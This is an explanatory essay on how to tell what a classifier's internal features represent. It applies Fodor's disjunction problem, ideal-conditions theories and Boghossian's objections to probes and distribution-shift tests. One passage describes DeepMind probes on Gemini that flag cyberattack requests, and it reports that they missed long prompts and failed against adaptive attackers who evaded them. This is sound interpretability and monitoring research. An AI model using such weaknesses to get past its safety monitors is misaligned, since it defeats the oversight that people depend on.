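# Ideal conditions, distribution-shift tests and what a classifier's concepts track

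## How a classifier's error can be confused with a different concept

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs into "horse" and "cow" or statements into "true" and "false". Most current classifiers are neural networks. Engineers supply thousands of labelled examples rather than rules for telling a horse from a cow, and an automatic procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs agree with the labels. The engineers choose the examples and the procedure, but not which properties of a photograph the finished network will respond to.

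When a classifier labels a cow as a horse, it may have a concept of horses and have misapplied it, or it may have a slightly different concept that includes some cows and have applied it correctly. Philosophers have debated the same question about human thought since the 1980s, and researchers who study the internal workings of neural networks now face it too.

### Features, content and probes

A network computes a long list of numbers at each layer between the photograph and the label. A feature is a measurable part of this internal activity. It may be a single artificial neuron's output or, more often, a direction, which is a weighted combination of many neurons' outputs. Researchers turned to directions because single neurons often respond strongly to several unrelated things, as Barez, Wu and colleagues explain in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

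Researchers also use "feature" for things outside the network. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from two influential papers, in which features are sometimes neurons or directions and sometimes dog snouts or the colour red. Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the activity that represents something, from its content, which is what the activity represents. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that this separates the question of where in the network the activity is from the question of what makes it represent cats and not, say, cat-shaped things. It is clearer to use "feature" for the activity and "content" for what it represents. A concept is a feature together with its content, such as a direction that represents horses. Properties of the photograph, like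 a mane or a dark background, are cues. A researcher can know exactly which direction is active and still be wrong about its content.

Researchers often look for features with a probe, a small classifier fitted to a network's internal activity to detect a property. The researcher runs labelled photographs through the network and records the activity *h* at one layer, which is a list of numbers for each photograph. In the simplest case, the probe is a set of weights *w* and a constant *b*, which a fitting procedure adjusts until the score *w·h + b* is high for horses and low for everything else. The weights define a direction, which the researcher usually names after the labels, in this case the "horse direction".

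### One record, several descriptions

Suppose a researcher finds a feature that is active on every horse and on no cow in 1,000 training photographs, none of which shows a cow at night. The researcher then runs 100 new photographs of cows at night through the network, and the feature is active on 70 of them.

If the feature represents horses, those 70 activations are false alarms. But "horse or cow at night" fits the training photographs just as well, because they included no cows at night. Under this description, the 70 activations are correct, and the errors are the 30 cows at night on which the feature stayed inactive. A more contrived description leaves no errors at all: "horse, or cow at night of the kind in those 70 photographs", where the kind is defined by whatever sets those cows apart (perhaps a longer neck in outline).

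| What the feature represents | Errors on 1,000 training photographs | False alarms on 100 cows at night | Misses on 100 cows at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| Horse or cow at night | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Horse, or cow at night of the kind in the 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Picking the description that leaves the fewest errors always leads to a contrived one, because a list of everything that activates a feature is itself a description, and the feature can never be wrong about it. Ruling out contrived descriptions does not help much, because the choice still depends on how often the feature is active. "Horse or cow at night" leaves 30 errors and "horse" leaves 70, but if the feature had been active on only 40 of the night photographs, "horse" would have left 40 errors and "horse or cow at night" 60. It would be odd if a feature's content changed when its activation rate crossed one half.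 The rate also depends on the researcher's threshold for calling a feature active, since activity comes in degrees. A higher threshold might turn 70 into 40 with nothing changed inside the network.

This is the disjunction problem, the difficulty of saying why a feature means "horse" and is sometimes wrong, rather than "horse or ...", with the apparent errors included in its meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces it to a 1984 paper by the philosopher Jerry Fodor, which argued against the theory that a mental symbol means whatever reliably causes it. *Naturalizing Content*, by the philosopher Boghossian, describes a person who sees a "deceptively horsey looking cow" and takes it for a horse. Under the simple causal theory, the symbol's meaning includes cows because a cow caused it, so the person has correctly identified a "cow or horse".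 The theory therefore can't explain how people make mistakes.

The argument applies almost unchanged to networks. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, note that an internal state may vary with an animal, with the pattern of light the animal reflects, and with whatever conditions produce errors. Measuring how closely the state varies with each does not settle which of them it represents. The night-time cow example appears in *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue between the researcher John Wentworth and the philosopher Steve Petersen. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several distinct concepts. Wentworth points out that a feature that represents only horses, but sometimes responds to cows by mistake, would show the same mix of responses, so a researcher could easily misdiagnose it as polysemantic.

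One reader of the dialogue proposed identifying mistakes by the predictions that follow from them. Suppose an observer in the dark is in its "horse" state, and someone then shines a flashlight on the animal, which is a cow. If the observer confidently expected to see a horse, it was wrong. If it expected brown fur or black-and-white patches with equal probability, "horse or cow at night" may simply be the right description of its state. This sensible proposal considers what the system does with its activations as well as the activations themselves. It works best for systems that make many predictions. A plain image classifier makes only one, the label "horse", and whether that label is wrong for a cow at night depends on what the people who wrote the labels decided "horse" should mean as an output.

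### What the feature tracks and what its designer wanted

A feature's content is separate from its designer's intention, though the two are easy to confuse. A designer who wanted a horse detector can count the 70 night-time activations as failures without settling what the feature represents. In the dialogue, Petersen makes the same point about a classifier that labels a raccoon as a cat. People call this a misrepresentation, Petersen says, because they apply their own standard that only real cats should get the label.

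PASCAL VOC is a collection of photographs that researchers long used to compare image classifiers. Roughly one fifth of its horse pictures carry a watermark in the lower left corner, and in a well-known case, a classifier relied on the watermark and failed when researchers removed it (*Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*, 2020). The organisers and contestants had overlooked the watermarks for many years, according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older type. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared it with a deep neural network, which did not use the watermark. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), they also found that show-jumping hurdles were a strong indicator of "horse". Clever Hans was a real horse, famous around 1900 for answering questions, who turned out to be responding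 to the questioners' facial expressions (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024).

The watermark is a spurious cue, meaning a property that goes with the label in the training data but is not what the evaluator wants to detect. It is spurious relative to the evaluator's interest, since nothing in the training photographs marks it as the wrong property to use. A feature that represented watermarks would be correct to activate on a watermarked photograph of a boat, even though it would be useless for detecting horses.

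Assuming a purpose makes error possible again, as *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) shows with a brain region that responds to faces. People often see faces in electrical outlets. Suppose the region responds to both alike. Judged by correlations alone, the region represents "face or electrical outlet", so neither response is an error. If a researcher assumes that the region's task is to identify other people, the response to the outlet becomes a misrepresentation. That conclusion is only as good as the assumption about the task. The task a classifier was designed for is easy to look up, but it is a further claim that a feature deep inside the network has the same task.

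Probes can also cause confusion, because a probe may not read the feature it is named after. Barez and colleagues warn that a probe can succeed by picking up something that merely correlates with its target, as word frequency does with part of speech. If most training horses stand in meadows, a "horse" probe may be detecting grass, even if the network has an excellent horse feature elsewhere. When such a probe fails on a horse in a stable, we learn nothing from the failure about the horse feature. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) found something close to this in language models. The feature most informative about a sentiment probe's output turned up in 87 of 100 cases and was almost equally active on positive and negative texts. It seems to respond to the text's subject area rather than its opinion.

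Barez and colleagues recommend a standard check on probes, which is to fit the same kind of probe to randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real labels. A small difference suggests that the probe succeeds because of its own flexibility. But the probe that detects grass would pass, since grass predicts the real labels and not the random ones. Even a probe that correctly detects horses may rely on activity that the network's later layers never use.

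### Two ways of trying to choose

One way to choose between "horse" and "horse or cow at night" is to look at what activates the feature under ideal conditions, meaning conditions under which only the thing represented would activate it. Boghossian calls these type 1 situations. Stampe, Dretske and Fodor debated versions of this idea for human thought, and a related tradition looks at the function that selection or training has given the feature. For vision, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists good lighting, a suitable distance and angle, and nothing large in the way. Photographs of cows at night lack good lighting. If only horses activate the feature in good light, then on this approach it represents horses, and the 70 activations are errors. If cows still activate it in good light, it must represent something broader. The approach works only if we can say which conditions are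 ideal without first assuming that the feature means "horse".

Distribution-shift tests are meant to work without that specification. A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data on which people test or use it, and the 100 night photographs are a small example. An evaluator can also test horses at night, deer at dusk, cows by day with the brightness turned down, or horses with the watermark removed, and record which cues the response depends on. Some results would favour one description over another. If the feature represents horses and errs in bad light, a deer at dusk should occasionally activate it, whereas "horse or cow at night" gives no reason to expect that. However, after each new batch of photographs, some contrived description will still fit all the results so far, so the evaluator also needs a reason to stop testing.

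### What depends on the choice

The descriptions agree about the training photographs but differ about the images on which people use the detector. Suppose a farmer installs the horse feature as a night-time alarm for stray horses, in a field where 10 horses and 1,000 cows pass the camera each month. If the feature catches every horse and the 70 per cent rate holds for cows, the alarm goes off 710 times a month, and only 10 of those alarms are for horses. A farmer who had seen the feature described as "horse or cow at night" would not have bought it for this purpose.

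Engineers at Google DeepMind met a similar problem in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). They fitted probes to the internal activity of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, to flag prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. Probes are attractive for this because the model computes the activity anyway. Their best probes did about as well as a separate language model acting as judge, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. But existing designs, fitted on short prompts, did not generalize to long ones. In the data used for fitting, "request for a cyberattack" and "request for a cyberattack in a short prompt" described the same examples.

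Some of the errors came from how the probes combined their scores. Averaging scores over the whole prompt dilutes the signal from a short harmful passage in a long prompt. When Kramár and colleagues used the highest score instead of the average, detection on long prompts improved without any change to the language model. An evaluator who had blamed the model's concept of a cyberattack would have tried to fix the wrong component. Broad reliability also required more varied training data, and even then the probes did little to stop attackers who kept adapting their prompts to evade detection.

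## The view that a feature means what activates it under ideal conditions

Trees in a seasonal climate usually add one ring a year, so a stump with twelve rings normally comes from a tree that lived for twelve years. In a very bad year a tree may not grow enough to add a ring, which leaves its stump with too few. Most people would say that the rings then misrepresent the tree's age, not that they correctly represent something else, such as the number of decent growing seasons. The philosopher Dennis Stampe used this example in 1977. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the idea is that the rings represent the tree's age because they match it under what Stampe called fidelity conditions, which here include normal weather, so they still represent its age when a drought makes the count wrong.

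The content of a horse feature could likewise depend only on which clear photographs activate it. Its content would then be the same whether it responded to 70 of the cows at night or, with a higher threshold, to 40.

People already interpret the readings of measuring instruments this way. A voltmeter with corroded terminals may read zero when there is a voltage across them. The reading still means that there is no voltage, so the corroded meter is wrong. *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (Fodor, 1984) points out that nobody takes a reading of zero to mean "either no voltage or corroded terminals".

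### The formula

Let F be a feature, P a property that a scene may have (such as containing a horse), and C a set of situations. The view is then:

> F represents P if, in every situation in C, F is active only when P is present.

The description of C must not mention what F means. If an evaluator defined C as "situations in which F makes no mistakes", the formula would be trivially true and wouldn't help the evaluator find F's mistakes, which was its purpose. Fodor likewise requires any theory of this kind to state its conditions without using words such as "means", "represents" or "true".

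Requiring that F be active only when P is present is too weak by itself to settle what F means. If F is active only when there is a horse, it is also active only when there is an animal, and only when there is a horse or a cow. Ryder (2009), in *Problems of representation II*, calls this the specificity problem and gives the example that any signal that a tuba is present is also a signal that a brass instrument is present. The simplest repair is to also require the converse, that within C every case of P activates F. Zalabardo (1995), in *A Problem for Information Theoretic Semantics*, states the view in terms of this converse, saying that under the right conditions it is a law that horses produce the "horse" symbol, and that horsy-looking cows must not produce it under those conditions.

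Together, the two halves of the formula can rule out candidate meanings for F. Suppose an evaluator collects clear photographs of 200 horses and 200 cows, and F is active on all the horses and none of the cows. "Animal" and "horse or cow" fail because the cows left F inactive. "Brown horse" fails if any of the horses were grey. "Horse" passes, but it would fail if F were also active on clear photographs of donkeys.

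### Writing C for a horse feature

Ryder lists some conditions under which a person's judgement that there is a tuba would be reliable: good light, an attentive observer, no trick mirrors, and nobody injecting chemicals into the observer's retina. An evaluator of an image classifier needs a similar list of conditions that someone could check without knowing what the feature means.

| Condition | Possible wording | Examples it excludes |
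|---|---|---|
| Image quality | The largest object is brightly lit, in focus and at least 200 pixels high | The 100 cows at night; a horse a mile away |
| Viewpoint | The camera is level with the object and sees it from the side | An animal seen from below or head-on |
| Occlusion | Nothing covers more than a tenth of the object | A cow behind a hedge |
| No conflicting cues | The object does not combine the marks of two different kinds of thing | A cow wearing a saddle; a papier-mâché horse |
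| No deliberate perturbation | Nobody has altered the pixels since the camera recorded them | A cow photograph edited to activate the feature |

The case for requiring good image quality is that a dark or blurred photograph has lost information before it reaches the network, and no feature could recover it. But Ryder notes that recognising tubas may take good light, whereas recognising stars takes darkness, so requiring photographs to be "brightly lit" would exclude every one on which a star detector works. The evaluator could instead require that the object stand out clearly from its background, which suits both stars and horses. This would readmit any cow at night with a sharp outline, and if some of those cows activate F, then F no longer represents horses. The evaluator therefore needs a reason to prefer "brightly lit" other than that it gives the expected answer.

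The viewpoint condition has a better independent justification. Solid objects with quite different shapes, including chairs and cars as well as horses, can have the same outline from certain angles. An evaluator could use 3D models of many objects to calculate which camera angles make them hardest to tell apart, then exclude those angles without mentioning horses.

Occlusion is harder to measure than it looks because some parts of an object are more informative than others. A branch across a cow's horns and a bucket in front of its udder might cover only a twentieth of the animal but hide most of what distinguishes it from a horse. The evaluator could instead require that no distinguishing part be hidden, but identifying those parts requires already knowing what the feature distinguishes, which is what the evaluator is trying to find out.

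Conflicting cues cause the most trouble. It seems fair for the evaluator to leave a cow wearing a saddle out of C, since it might confuse anyone. But suppose that every horse photograph in a collection carries a photographer's watermark, and that F responds only to the watermark. A photograph of a boat with the same watermark also has conflicting cues. If the evaluator leaves out all such photographs, F will be active on all the horses in C and on nothing else, and the formula will imply that a watermark detector represents horses. To avoid this, C has to include watermarked boats and horses without watermarks. The evaluator then has to explain why the saddled cow should stay out, which is hard to do without assuming that the feature is meant to detect the animal rather than the saddle.

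The ban on deliberate perturbation matches a standard exclusion in philosophy. Hallucinogenic drugs or well-placed electrodes could presumably produce the brain activity that normally goes with seeing a dog, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that normal conditions plausibly rule them out. They are excluded because the activity no longer depends on the scene in the usual way. An evaluator can often check for deliberate perturbation by looking at the file's history. The ban should also cover interventions, in which a researcher sets F's activity directly, since these are the closest thing a network has to electrodes. It does not cover disguises, because a cow painted to look like a horse can appear in an unaltered photograph.

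For a language model, C must also cover the surrounding text. Here P is present when a passage describes a horse, and the evaluator might require a plain, literal description with no earlier text that changes what its words mean. This excludes "hold your horses" and any passage that begins by announcing that "horse" will now mean "cow". The justification is the same as for light, since these contexts disturb the usual relation between words and what they describe.

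Questions are harder to handle. "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" can make a person think of dogs when no dog is present, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks what is abnormal about that. Similarly, a language model's horse feature might well be active after the model reads "Which animal neighs?", and that activity would help produce the answer. Boghossian makes a similar point about a person whose thoughts drift from horses to cows. No cow caused the cow thought, yet nothing went wrong. To rule out such cases, ideal conditions would have to exclude thinking as well as error. This objection largely does not apply to an image classifier that receives one photograph and no text, but it is serious for a language model, because almost any passage about saddles or stables might activate the horse feature by association. If C excluded all such passages, very little text would be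 left to test.

### What the formula leaves open

Even if the evaluator settles on a satisfactory C, a difficulty remains, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Fodor's 1984 paper. If only dogs produce a certain brain state under good conditions, the state might mean "dog" or "dog under good conditions", and nothing that happens under good conditions could distinguish the two.

This objection applies fully to image classifiers, including the example that the view was supposed to handle. C contains no photographs taken at night, so "horse", "horse in good light" and "horse, or cow at night" are true of exactly the same photographs in C. If one of them satisfies the formula, they all do. The formula can rule out "horse or cow" because C contains cows, but it cannot rule out a description that adds only cases outside C.

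A defender could forbid descriptions that mention the viewing conditions. One justification comes from the philosopher Robert Rupert's Best Test Theory, which covers only terms for natural kinds, such as animal species and chemical substances, and holds that a symbol means the kind that triggers it most reliably. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that "fox-on-a-dark-night-at-a-distance" does not seem to be a natural kind. By the same reasoning, the theory would rule out "horse or cow at night". This helps with horses and perhaps with some diseases, but it helps less with a feature that someone suspects of representing lies or requests for a cyberattack, since neither is a natural kind in any obvious sense.

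Fodor argued instead that "voltage" is a better description than "voltage with clean terminals" because we know what a voltmeter is for. To show why purpose matters, he compared a thermometer with a coin in his pocket. The coin expands and contracts with both the temperature of the air and that of his body. If either stays fixed, the coin's diameter tracks the other. There is no fact about which temperature the coin represents and which is a background condition, because nobody made the coin to measure anything. A feature in the middle of a trained network may be more like the coin than the thermometer, unless training can give it a purpose, as Dretske proposed for human learners.

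A related objection is that even if F means "horse" in good light, it might not mean the same at night, because the conditions might change the meaning. Stampe had mentioned that wood-boring insects might produce rings in a tree. Fodor replied that even if normal rings represent a tree's age, rings made by insects don't necessarily represent its age incorrectly. They might represent the insects' damage, or nothing. We know only that the rings would have represented the age if they had formed normally.

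An evaluator of a classifier can partly answer this objection by examining what the rest of the network does with the feature. In a simple classifier, the next layer multiplies F's activity by the same weights whatever the light. If a researcher raises F's activity by a fixed amount and the score for the label "horse" rises equally in day and night photographs, the network uses the feature in the same way under both conditions, which is some reason to assign it the same content in both. If another feature that responds to darkness cancels F's effect at night, the case for assigning the same content is much weaker. The objection therefore seems less damaging for a network that researchers can inspect than for a tree.

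The view also implies that a feature can't be wrong under ideal conditions, since those conditions fix its content. Fodor openly accepted this consequence and thought that any causal theory would have to. It may be a more serious problem for classifiers than it looks. Imagine that F is active on every horse in C and on one clear, well-lit cow out of 10,000, with nothing unusual about the cow. Most engineers would call this an error, but under the formula as stated, F does not represent horses. The evaluator could add a condition to exclude that cow, but would need a reason that applied to more than one photograph.

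### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor later tried to do without ideal conditions. His basic idea was that mistakes depend on correct uses, but not the reverse. Ryder's example is a carrot that looks like a pencil. The carrot can make someone think "pencil" only because pencils do and it looks like one. But pencils would still make people think "pencil" if every carrot were bright purple.

For the horse feature, the theory has three requirements, following the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy:

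1. It is a law that horses activate F.
2. If anything else activates F, it does so only because horses do, and horses would activate F even if it did not.
3. This dependence holds at the present time and is not just a matter of history.

Fodor needed the last requirement because of cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so first, but salivation does not mean "food".

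If F represents horses, cows at night should activate it only because horses do. To test this, an evaluator would have to stop horses from activating F and see whether the cows still do, and then do the reverse. An engineer could do this to a network, whereas philosophers can only imagine doing it to a mind. The difficulty is that there are several ways to stop each animal from activating F. The philosopher Robert Cummins sets them out in *Covariance II*, using shrews that people mistake for mice. Shrews and mice both produce a mousy appearance, which produces the thought "mouse". Similarly, suppose that horses and cows at night both produce a certain pixel pattern, which activates F.

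| What the evaluator changes | Do horses activate F? | Do cows at night activate F? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes |
| The network, so that the pattern no longer activates F | No | No |
| The cow photographs, so that they lack the pattern | Yes | No |
| The horse photographs, so that they lack the pattern | No | Yes |

To get the result Fodor wanted, the evaluator has to stop horses from activating F by changing the network, and stop cows from activating it by changing their photographs. An evaluator who instead changed the network to stop the cows and the photographs to stop the horses would find that F's response to horses depends on its response to cows at night. By the same reasoning, F would then represent cows at night. Cummins admits to having no conclusive argument against stipulating the first procedure, but doubts that anything so contrived could explain why a representation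 means "mouse".

It would be better to use one rule for both animals. Boghossian, who argues that asymmetric dependence needs ideal conditions after all, states the theory in terms of which imagined changes are closest to the actual world. An evaluator could take "closest" to mean the smallest change in the network's weights. Suppose that F's score is 1.5 times a measure of horse-like shape plus 1 times a measure of horse-like texture, and that F is active when the score is above 1. A horse has 1 for both measures, so it scores 2.5 and activates F. A cow at night has 1 for shape and 0 for texture, because its coat is invisible, so it scores 1.5 and also activates F.

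The smallest change that stops the cow from activating F, measured by the sum of the squared changes to the two weights, lowers the shape weight from 1.5 to 1. The horse then scores 2 and still activates F. The smallest change that stops the horse lowers both weights by 0.75, to 0.75 and 0.25. The cow then scores 0.75, so it stops too. Stopping horses therefore stops cows at night, but not the reverse. The theory requires this asymmetry, and the evaluator has used the same rule throughout.

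This result is fragile. If darkness exaggerates the cow's outline so that its shape measure is 2, the cow scores 3, and the smallest change to the weights that stops either animal from activating F leaves the other still activating it. Neither activation depends on the other, so the theory no longer implies that F represents horses. The asymmetry also disappears if the evaluator looks for the smallest change to the photographs instead of the weights, because removing the pattern from one animal's photographs never affects the other's. An evaluator can carry out the test, but the answer depends on how changes are measured, which the theory does not specify.

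Causes that bypass the senses are also a problem for the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection by Adams and Aizawa that electrodes could trigger almost any brain state, and would do so whether or not dogs could trigger it. According to Ryder, Fodor replied that the theory gives only sufficient conditions for having a content, so it does not apply to such states. Ryder thinks the theory might then apply to nothing. The problem is a practical one for neural networks, because a researcher can set any feature's activity directly. The theory needs to count only causes that arrive through the input, which brings back one of the conditions in C.

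### The animal or the picture of it

Every horse that activates F does so through an array of pixels, so a theory must explain why F represents the horse and not the pattern in the pixels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this objection against both the ideal-conditions theory and Fodor's asymmetric-dependence theory. Ideal conditions do not help, because horses produce images of horses in good light as well as in bad. Asymmetric dependence strengthens the objection. If the pattern stopped activating F, horses would stop activating it too, but if horses changed their appearance, the pattern would still activate it. By Fodor's test, the link between the pattern and F is therefore the fundamental one. And if F represents the pattern, it makes no error when it activates for a cow at night that produces the pattern.

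Fodor answered that people don't rely on a fixed set of sensory patterns to recognise a cow. They can recognise one by its smell, by a ripple in the grass or by someone's report, and with enough background knowledge almost any experience will do. The list of such experiences is open-ended, and in Fodor's view that means it can't be part of a law. Ryder finds this reasonable for beliefs but notes that it doesn't work for perceptual systems that are hardwired and can't draw on general knowledge.

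An image classifier is much closer to such a system than to a person with beliefs. It receives information from the world by only one route, and its possible inputs are finite. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and if each can take 256 values, there are 256 to the power of 150,528 possible images. That is far too many to list, but the network's weights determine exactly which of them activate F. So Fodor's reply fails here, and the objection is stronger against a classifier than against a human mind. The reply has somewhat more force for a model that receives text, sound and images, because such a model has more routes to the same feature.

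Asymmetric dependence also has trouble with kinds that people can't tell apart. People once could not tell jadeite from nephrite and called both jade. If jadeite had stopped producing the thought "jade", nephrite would have stopped as well, and vice versa. Since each connection depends on the other, on this theory the thought can't mean "jadeite" or "nephrite". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that it can't mean "jade" either, because the connection with jade and the connections with the two minerals also depend on each other.

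This situation is likely to be common in image classification, since a photograph leaves out weight, smell, chemistry and everything below the surface. Suppose a type of malignant growth looks exactly like a benign one on a scan, and only a biopsy can tell them apart. Under asymmetric dependence, a feature that responds to both would have no content. The older appeal to ideal conditions gives the more sensible answer that the feature represents growths of either type, because both activate it however clear the scan is. A hospital that wanted to detect cancer would still count the benign cases as false alarms, but clearer scans would not reduce their number.

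## The view that ideal conditions cannot be specified or recognised

In *Naturalizing Content*, Boghossian argues that no description of the ideal conditions could exclude everything it needs to exclude, and that anyone who happened on the right conditions could never know they were the right ones. He also argues that asymmetric dependence, which Fodor designed to avoid relying on ideal conditions, does rely on them.

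Boghossian is arguing against theories that try to explain how a physical thing such as a brain can mean anything, so he doesn't let them describe the ideal conditions, C, in words like "means" or "believes". Someone evaluating a classifier only wants to know what one feature represents, and she can assume she knows what a horse is. Some of the objections then lose their force, but others are nearly as serious for her as for the philosopher. Boghossian and his critics write about human thought, so every application of their arguments to classifiers here is an inference.

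### Things that no available test can tell apart

Suppose a thinker cannot tell X from Y in any situation that she could physically reach. Then whatever conditions C a theorist chooses, if X can cause a certain thought in C, Y can cause it too, and the theory implies that the thought means "X or Y".

Boghossian thinks this is wrong for names of natural kinds. He follows the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, who held that "gold" names whatever kind most of certain local samples belong to. Iron pyrites isn't gold, even if a few of the samples were pyrites. Likewise, "water" names H2O. Philosophers often test theories of meaning with XYZ, an imaginary liquid that people would call water although it is a different substance. XYZ does not refute the appeal to ideal conditions, because people could reach situations in which they could tell it from H2O.

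Boghossian therefore imagines a further substance, ABC, which is plentiful on Pluto and differs detectably from H2O only in gravitational fields like those inside black holes, where nobody would survive long enough to measure anything. He knows of nothing in physics that rules such a substance out. In every situation open to humans, ABC would make people think "water" just as H2O does, so the theory implies that "water" means "H2O or ABC". He assumes that most people would disagree and would say that calling ABC "water" is a mistake, even though nobody could detect it.

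Fodor responded by adding the condition that a symbol can mean X only if some X has actually caused it. This rules out ABC, which has never left Pluto. Boghossian replies that no unicorn has ever caused anyone to think of one, so the theory would have to treat the concept "unicorn" as a compound of simpler concepts, whether or not it is one. The condition also doesn't solve the problem. If lakes and rivers contained traces of ABC, it would sometimes cause the thought "water" and so pass Fodor's test, but it would still seem to be an impurity, like pyrites among samples of gold.

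This problem also arises for image classifiers in ordinary cases. A photograph of a horse can be almost identical to a photograph of a good print of it, and a malignant growth may look just like a benign one on every scan. However, the evaluator often has information that the classifier lacks. A hospital can identify a malignant growth by biopsy, whereas nobody can identify ABC. The evaluator could therefore specify that every growth in C is malignant. The feature would then be active on malignant growths and on nothing else in C, and the formula would imply that it represents malignant growths.

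That would be a mistake, because if she had admitted only benign growths, she could have shown that the same feature represents benign growths. If she admits both types, the feature represents growths of either type. C alone would determine what the feature represents.

This seems an acceptable result for a feature, even though "H2O or ABC" is a strange meaning for "water". People intend "water" to name a single kind of stuff, including whatever they can't yet detect about it, and a feature in an image classifier has no evident counterpart to that intention. The ABC argument therefore only slightly weakens the case for using ideal conditions with image features. It may weaken the case more for a language model, which learns the word "water" from people who use it with that intention.

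### Beliefs that lead from anything to anything

Boghossian argues that nearly anything can cause nearly any thought, given suitable background beliefs. For example, someone in Australia with healthy eyes might see a currawong in excellent light and think it is a magpie. The person may believe that Australia has no currawongs, or may have heard a currawong call and believe that magpies sound like that. Or the person may trust the Pope on every subject, and the Pope has declared this bird a magpie.

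C would then have to guarantee that the person holds none of the beliefs that could lead from some other thing to "magpie". The list of such beliefs is endless, and its entries are beliefs with particular contents, which are what the theory was supposed to explain. Podlaskowski (2010), in *Reconciling semantic dispositionalism with semantic holism*, calls these two problems the infinity objection and the circularity objection. He thinks a theorist can answer both, but he reads Boghossian as holding that any escape from the first leads to the second. For example, "no misleading beliefs about birds" avoids the endless list, but it picks out the beliefs by what they are about.

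Boghossian's next argument grants that C is correct and asks how anyone could find that out. A theorist would have to check that being in C guarantees the following:

> not B₁, and not B₂, and not B₃, and so on,

where each B is a set of background beliefs that could make something other than a magpie cause the thought. To check that a purely physical description leaves out a given belief, the theorist needs to know what must be physically present for anyone to have it. But theories of this type usually offer only sufficient conditions for meaning. They imply that a symbol means "magpie" if certain facts hold, and imply nothing about symbols for which those facts don't hold. A bolder theorist could claim to have conditions that are both necessary and sufficient. The list would still be endless, so nobody could finish checking it. Boghossian infers that there is no point in constructing such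 theories.

### Why Fodor's theory needs ideal conditions too

Suppose that horses, cows at night and deer at dusk all activate a feature F. On Fodor's theory, F represents horses if the other two activate it only because horses do. Boghossian asks which imagined changes to the world would make this true. Suppose some changes stop the cows from activating F and others stop the deer, but none stops both while horses still activate it. The facts would then fit equally well if F's basic connection were with a more complicated property that combines being a horse with being one of the other two. To single out horses, there has to be some change after which only horses activate F, and the situation after that change is an ideal condition.

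Fodor replied that his situations break the laws of nature, whereas the traditional ideal conditions are supposed to be possible. Boghossian grants the difference but says it does not affect his objections. In a network there is hardly any difference, because the "laws" that connect cows with F are the network's weights, which an engineer can edit.

Fodor's theory also depends on which imagined change is smallest, and Boghossian thinks that no acceptable way of measuring change gives the answers Fodor needs. Fodor had argued that "water" means H2O and not XYZ because it would take more to make people apply the word only to XYZ than only to H2O. In both cases people would need an infallible way of telling the liquids apart, but to track XYZ they would also have to give up their intention to use "water" for the kind of stuff in their local samples.

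Boghossian replies that the first step may require a much smaller change for one liquid than for the other. Perhaps a tiny alteration to the tissue in people's nostrils would make XYZ stink, while only large changes to people and their surroundings would make H2O unmistakable. In physical terms, the world where people apply "water" only to XYZ could then be the closer one. Fodor could count a change of intention as very large, but he would then be using facts about meaning to measure the distance, which his own rules forbid.

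The same difficulty explains why the results of changing a network's weights can be fragile. An evaluator can choose her measure before she sees the results, which a philosopher comparing possible worlds can't easily do. But she would still need a reason to think that her measure has anything to do with content.

### Miller's reply

In a 2003 symposium, Alan Weir and Alexander Miller both defended dispositionalism, the family of theories on which what people mean depends on what they are disposed to do. Weir sketched a behaviourist version. Miller distinguished Boghossian's circularity, open-endedness and certification objections and argued that each fails. He concluded that Boghossian had given no general reason to think the search for ideal conditions hopeless, so philosophers must judge each proposal case by case, though he did not conclude that anyone had found the right conditions.

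According to Podlaskowski, Miller had earlier argued, in 1997, that the endless list defeated even a sophisticated theory modelled on David Lewis's work, which defines mental states by the roles they play together. McManus answered in 2000 that any claim with an "other things being equal" clause is just as open-ended. A struck match lights unless it is wet, or there is no oxygen, or someone has coated it in wax. Nobody could complete this list, but we don't usually conclude that matches have no tendency to light. This seems a good reply to the complaint that the list is endless, though it doesn't answer the complaint that the entries are beliefs.

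Podlaskowski offers an answer to that second complaint. On his theory, the content of a thought depends on a network of dispositions, including dispositions to infer one thing from another. Someone who accepts that magpie droppings mean magpies are nearby, and then finds some droppings, will think of magpies without seeing one. A theorist can describe this as one disposition setting off another, without mentioning what any belief is about. But each disposition still has to operate under "appropriate conditions", and Podlaskowski stays neutral on what those are, so the original problem may simply arise again for each disposition.

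As for certification, C could fix what a symbol means even if nobody could prove that it did, since many facts hold without anyone being able to prove them. This is a reasonable philosophical claim about the nature of meaning, but it doesn't help an evaluator decide whether to trust a detector.

A recent proposal by Jared Warren shows what judging case by case involves. Miller and Olivia Sultanescu discuss it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022). Warren holds that Jones means addition by "+" if, in the overwhelming majority of normal situations, Jones is stably disposed to answer with the sum. He explains "normal" and "stably" apparently without mentioning meaning. Situations are normal when nothing interferes with Jones's thinking, such as mind-bending chemicals in the air, drunkenness, exhaustion or a bad hangover. The disposition is stable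 if the ratio of other answers to sums tends towards zero as the number of questions grows.

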